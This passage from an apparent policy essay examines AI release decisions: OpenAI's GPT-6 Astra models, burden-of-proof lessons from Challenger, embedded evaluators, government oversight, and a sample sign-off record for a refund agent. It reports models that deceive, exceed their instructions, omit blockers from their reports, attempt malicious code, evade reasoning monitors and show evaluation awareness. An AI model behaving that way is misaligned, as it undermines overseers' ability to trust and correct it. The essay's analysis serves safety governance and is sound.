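On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level, and it paused only the internal activities with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28, then confirmed on September 1 that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI can argue that it kept to the purpose of its rule, since it wrote new requirements and paused the work that didn't meet them. But it described those requirements only in general terms, such as isolating untrusted code from the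 internet, so outsiders can't check whether a complete Critical standard existed before the work resumed.

This weakens the main advantage of a threshold, which is that a company commits itself before it knows which model the rule will delay. A better rule would specify in advance the required safeguards, how testers will measure them, and what result would be good enough. OpenAI's framework calls for the first two and for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so the company may well have such pass marks internally, but it doesn't have to publish them.

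### The decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Within a month, OpenAI released one model and cancelled the next:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release on September 3, with advanced cyber functions restricted | Cancellation on September 28, before a planned October launch |
| Main worry | Cyberattacks, by users or by the model itself | Deception, and going beyond what users asked for |
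| Stated standard | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | "The bar" for safety |
| Evidence at the time | Several announcements and a long system card | A short explanation from the head of safety systems |

OpenAI published many scores for GPT-6 Astra, including the refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks and the zero on planted targets, but it didn't say in its announcements which scores would have stopped the launch. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI would have waited if Astra had refused 80% of the jailbreak requests instead of 91.5%. The announcements also omit what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether any member disagreed and whether the board's committee reviewed the decision.

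The timing raises a further doubt. On September 1, OpenAI said it had concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, but also that a new wave of red teaming was still under way. Two days later it released the model and reported that the new rounds had validated its improvements. Most of the results may have been in by September 1, but announcing a conclusion before the last test has finished makes it harder for anyone to report a bad result.

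The restrictions are easier to defend. In the standard release, OpenAI had Astra refuse advanced cyber tasks such as writing a demonstration exploit. A small group of testers could use those functions, and other defenders would get them later through the Daybreak Blue programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate security work. It accepted that in order to lower the risk from malicious users. The restrictions do less about the second danger OpenAI had named, a model that acts without permission. For that, OpenAI relied on the model's alignment and on monitors, and it admitted on launch day that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

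Much less is on record about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Jackson adds that it was more prone to both than earlier models. Neither account includes a score or the name of a test.

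OpenAI's decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't seem to have involved a capability threshold. The 2025 framework sets thresholds for what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none for how often it deceives people. Deception matters only as evidence about safeguards, because OpenAI can cite "sufficiently minimal indications" of it as part of an argument that a model is safe. The company therefore stopped the model on a criterion that outsiders couldn't have applied. The decision may have been right, and OpenAI deserves credit for it, but it doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

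The bar might be absolute, such as a maximum rate of deception, or relative, such as "no worse than the model already on sale". On the day of the cancellation, AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra had tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of its simulations. OpenAI kept that model on the market. If the bar was absolute, it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra still met it after AISI's result. If it was relative, a slightly worse model can lower the bar for every later model.

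### How GPT-6.2 Astra passed

In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under its own heading, "Blocker Deception". OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions with extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent.

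These results would fit a relative bar with an exception for failures that OpenAI can reduce in other ways, or equally well an absolute bar that both GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 cleared. The exception also needs a condition, because a customer who builds an agent on the model without Codex doesn't automatically get the instructions that reduce the omissions.

Similar scores may not mean similar safety. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make a good alignment score weaker evidence of safety for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra.

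OpenAI said it would keep building on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra while it worked on the failings. Reworking a model that has failed is sensible, but repeated attempts can make a pass less reliable. Suppose an unsafe model passes by luck 10% of the time. If a developer tests five unsafe versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The decision file should therefore state how many versions failed before one passed, and the last version should undergo some tests that the developer didn't use while improving it.

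A system card for the cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, would show most clearly what standard a model must meet to be deployed. OpenAI already writes system cards for related models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes sections on deceptive interactions and planted targets. If OpenAI published the same two sections for GPT-6.1 Astra, with the dangerous details removed, readers could compare a model that failed with one that passed.

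### The burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. The classic example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

On a call on the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. The forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch, and they feared the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen and let hot gas through. They recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F, the lowest on any earlier flight. NASA managers criticized the evidence, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection. Challenger broke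 apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that NASA had expected his side to prove the launch was unsafe, reversing the usual requirement that a contractor prove it was safe. The engineers had no such proof, partly because they had concentrated on the flights with damaged seals. The commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The flights without damage provided the missing evidence, as failed attacks do in a red-team report.

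In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's engineers and managers had accepted damage to the seals on one flight after another until it seemed normal, and that NASA's culture required figures the engineers couldn't supply that night. She rejects the common view that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to their schedule. If she is right, reversing the burden of proof isn't enough, because an AI company that has launched several models without a disaster, despite a known weakness to prompt injection, may stop counting the weakness as a reason for doubt.

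The costs of the two possible mistakes determine where the burden belongs. Let p be the chance that a system has a serious flaw, L the loss if it launches with that flaw, and C the cost of waiting long enough to find and repair it. Waiting is better if

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

Suppose a stolen database would cost the invented retailer $2 million and a month's delay would cost $20,000. The manager should wait if the chance of a flaw is above 1%, and it was still 15% after the better team's clean test. Under the rule "launch unless the testers can export the database", she would launch, because they never managed to export it.

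For catastrophic harms, nobody knows p or L well enough to use the formula, but C/L is so small that demanding proof of danger makes no sense. Demanding proof of perfect safety would prevent every launch, since no amount of testing can provide it. Whoever carries the burden of proof needs to know how much evidence will meet it, which is another reason to set the pass mark in advance.

OpenAI now puts the burden of proof on those who claim safety in two cases. It treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can rule that out. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a rule for alarms during training and testing. If OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish conclusively within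 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The engineers at Thiokol would have won under such a rule, because NASA couldn't have shown in half an hour that the seals were safe.

The rule protects only work that the monitors cover. They weren't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. The burden is less certain at launch, because the leadership can deploy a model without a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, which must be confident in the safeguards before it gives one.

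### Dissent and launch dates

The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval for Challenger didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had first advised against the launch and still opposed it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the company's approval, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. A refusal to sign achieves little if someone else can sign and the officials who make the final decision never learn of it.

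OpenAI's framework lets employees report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. Since January 2026, California law has barred retaliation against staff who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel for doing so. These protections help someone who believes the company is breaking its rules, but a tester who thinks it followed the rules and still made a bad decision needs a guaranteed way to put her objection in front of the person who signs.

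The red team could write its own recommendation, which no one else may edit. The signatory would answer each objection in writing, and both texts would go to whoever can reverse the decision. Each objection should state what evidence would settle it. "I don't trust this model" gives the signatory nothing to act on, but "we haven't tested attacks by employees, and two days with a staff account would be enough" lets her decide whether to run the test. In August, Anthropic admitted that senior staff had argued for two different risk ratings. This is a small example of useful dissent, because readers learned that the evidence supported both.

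Testers can also object too often. A tester who objects to every launch, perhaps to protect himself in case of an accident, will soon have no influence. But a company whose last ten decision files contain no dissent probably has a bigger problem, given how uncertain the evidence is.

Launch dates make all of this harder, because the losses from a delay are easier to see than the accident it prevents. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before DevDay, its developer conference. Jackson notes that some users promptly said they would switch to Anthropic's models. The decision shows that a company can resist such pressure, at least when the test results are clearly bad, but not what the company would do with a borderline result. A developer can reduce the pressure with little effort by announcing the date only after someone has signed, and by fixing the pass mark before anyone has seen the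 scores.

### Assessors from outside

In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Under the terms Anthropic described in October in *An update on independent evaluators*, six people from METR have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can no longer veto the reports, as it could in the earlier pilot.

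Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access too. On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

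The agreements differ:

| | Work | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of this kind so far | METR sets its own priorities, but only within the agreed run and access |
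| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, on the company's own alignment tests | No published results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted report.

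The direct line to the committee may be the most valuable term, because it lets assessors report findings to people who can stop a release without going through the people who want it. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging. GPT-6.1 Astra was an internal model when OpenAI cancelled it. If assessors found the same problems in a future model and OpenAI planned to release it anyway, Transluce could warn the committee but couldn't publish its results until the model was out.

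Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would know that information is missing but not what it is.

OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time for repairs before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is standard for software flaws, and it makes sense for a jailbreak that works today. It makes less sense for a finding that the company's tests are unreliable, because readers need that information before the launch and no criminal can exploit it. An agreement could allow a long delay for working jailbreaks and almost none for findings about unreliable tests.

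No assessor on this list can stop a release, and most of their work isn't tied to one. METR designed its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to examine whole companies at regular intervals instead of one model before its launch. Periodic reviews are good at finding weaknesses in a company's methods, and they put evaluators under less time pressure, but a signatory needs to know about the specific model under consideration. Findings that arrive a month after the launch can only lead to a withdrawal, which is harder to order than a delay.

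### Government power over release

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but that it shouldn't have been OpenAI's decision. A company earns a great deal by having the best model on the market, while much of the harm from a bad one falls on outsiders. Even if one developer behaves well, a competitor can use the delay to overtake it. Jackson also argues that OpenAI forfeited some trust by waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

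OpenAI accepts part of this argument. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. The later *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) would have all leading developers show at successive thresholds that their safeguards are adequate before they go further. One reason it gives is that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would lie and how a developer would pass it, so it has the same gap as OpenAI's own framework.

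The case against an outside authority is also strong. The developer knows its model best, and governments have trouble hiring people who could check its claims. FedRAMP, for example, spent years on Microsoft's GCC High and then approved it without resolving its doubts. Officials also tend to be blamed for accidents but not for lost benefits, which may make them too cautious. Delays do harm if defenders have to wait for tools that would help them find flaws before attackers do. A government can also misuse the power. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, although there was no agreed way to judge how severe it was.

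That episode shows that governments already have some power over release, and the EU's is the most systematic. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that refuses. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch, however, so it will usually act after a model is on the market. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but its law doesn't create an authority to approve models. Britain's AISI tests models with the developers' cooperation and can't block their release.

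In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying the most advanced AI systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

A narrower power would avoid much of the difficulty. An authority could delay a release for a fixed period, say 30 days, if the decision file lacks a pass mark, a named signatory, an answer to each objection or the results of a test that the developer said it would run. Officials can notice that one of these is missing without understanding the model as well as its developer does. They wouldn't be vouching for the model's safety, so the company couldn't use their approval as an excuse, and the fixed period would limit the damage if they were wrong. A developer determined to launch a dangerous model could still write a complete file and wait. But it would have to state openly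 what risks it was accepting, and its board, insurers and the courts could use that statement later.

### A decision record for the refund agent

The manager at the invented retailer postpones the launch planned for 28 May, because the disclosure finding is still open and she decided before the test that such a finding would block it. The new order lookup arrives on 5 June. The testers make 300 more attempts at each of two goals and finish on 19 June. They get no other customer's details, and an engineer confirms that the lookup has no permission to return them. They divert one refund, as they did in the May retest. That makes 2 successes in 600 attempts, which leaves the expected loss at about $3,300 a month and lowers the upper bound from $15,800 to $10,500. She then signs this record:

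> I, Marta Kowalczyk, head of customer service, approve the refund agent for release on 22 June. It can read only the orders of the customer it is answering, reply only to the email address on the order, and pay at most $200 per refund. I rely on the red team's report of 19 June and on the engineer's check of the lookup's permissions. I accept an expected loss of $3,300 a month from diverted refunds, and probably no more than $10,500, if attackers send emails like those we tested. Nobody has tested how well the clerk catches fraud. Pavel Dusek of the red team objects that an employee could still plant instructions in an order record. He will test this with a staff account by 10 July, and I accept the risk until then. This approval ends on 22 September. The agent must stop paying refunds, and I must review this decision, if it discloses even one other customer's details, if thieves divert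 more than 30 refunds in a month, if someone publishes a working attack, or if anyone changes the model, the system prompt, the payment tool or the order lookup.
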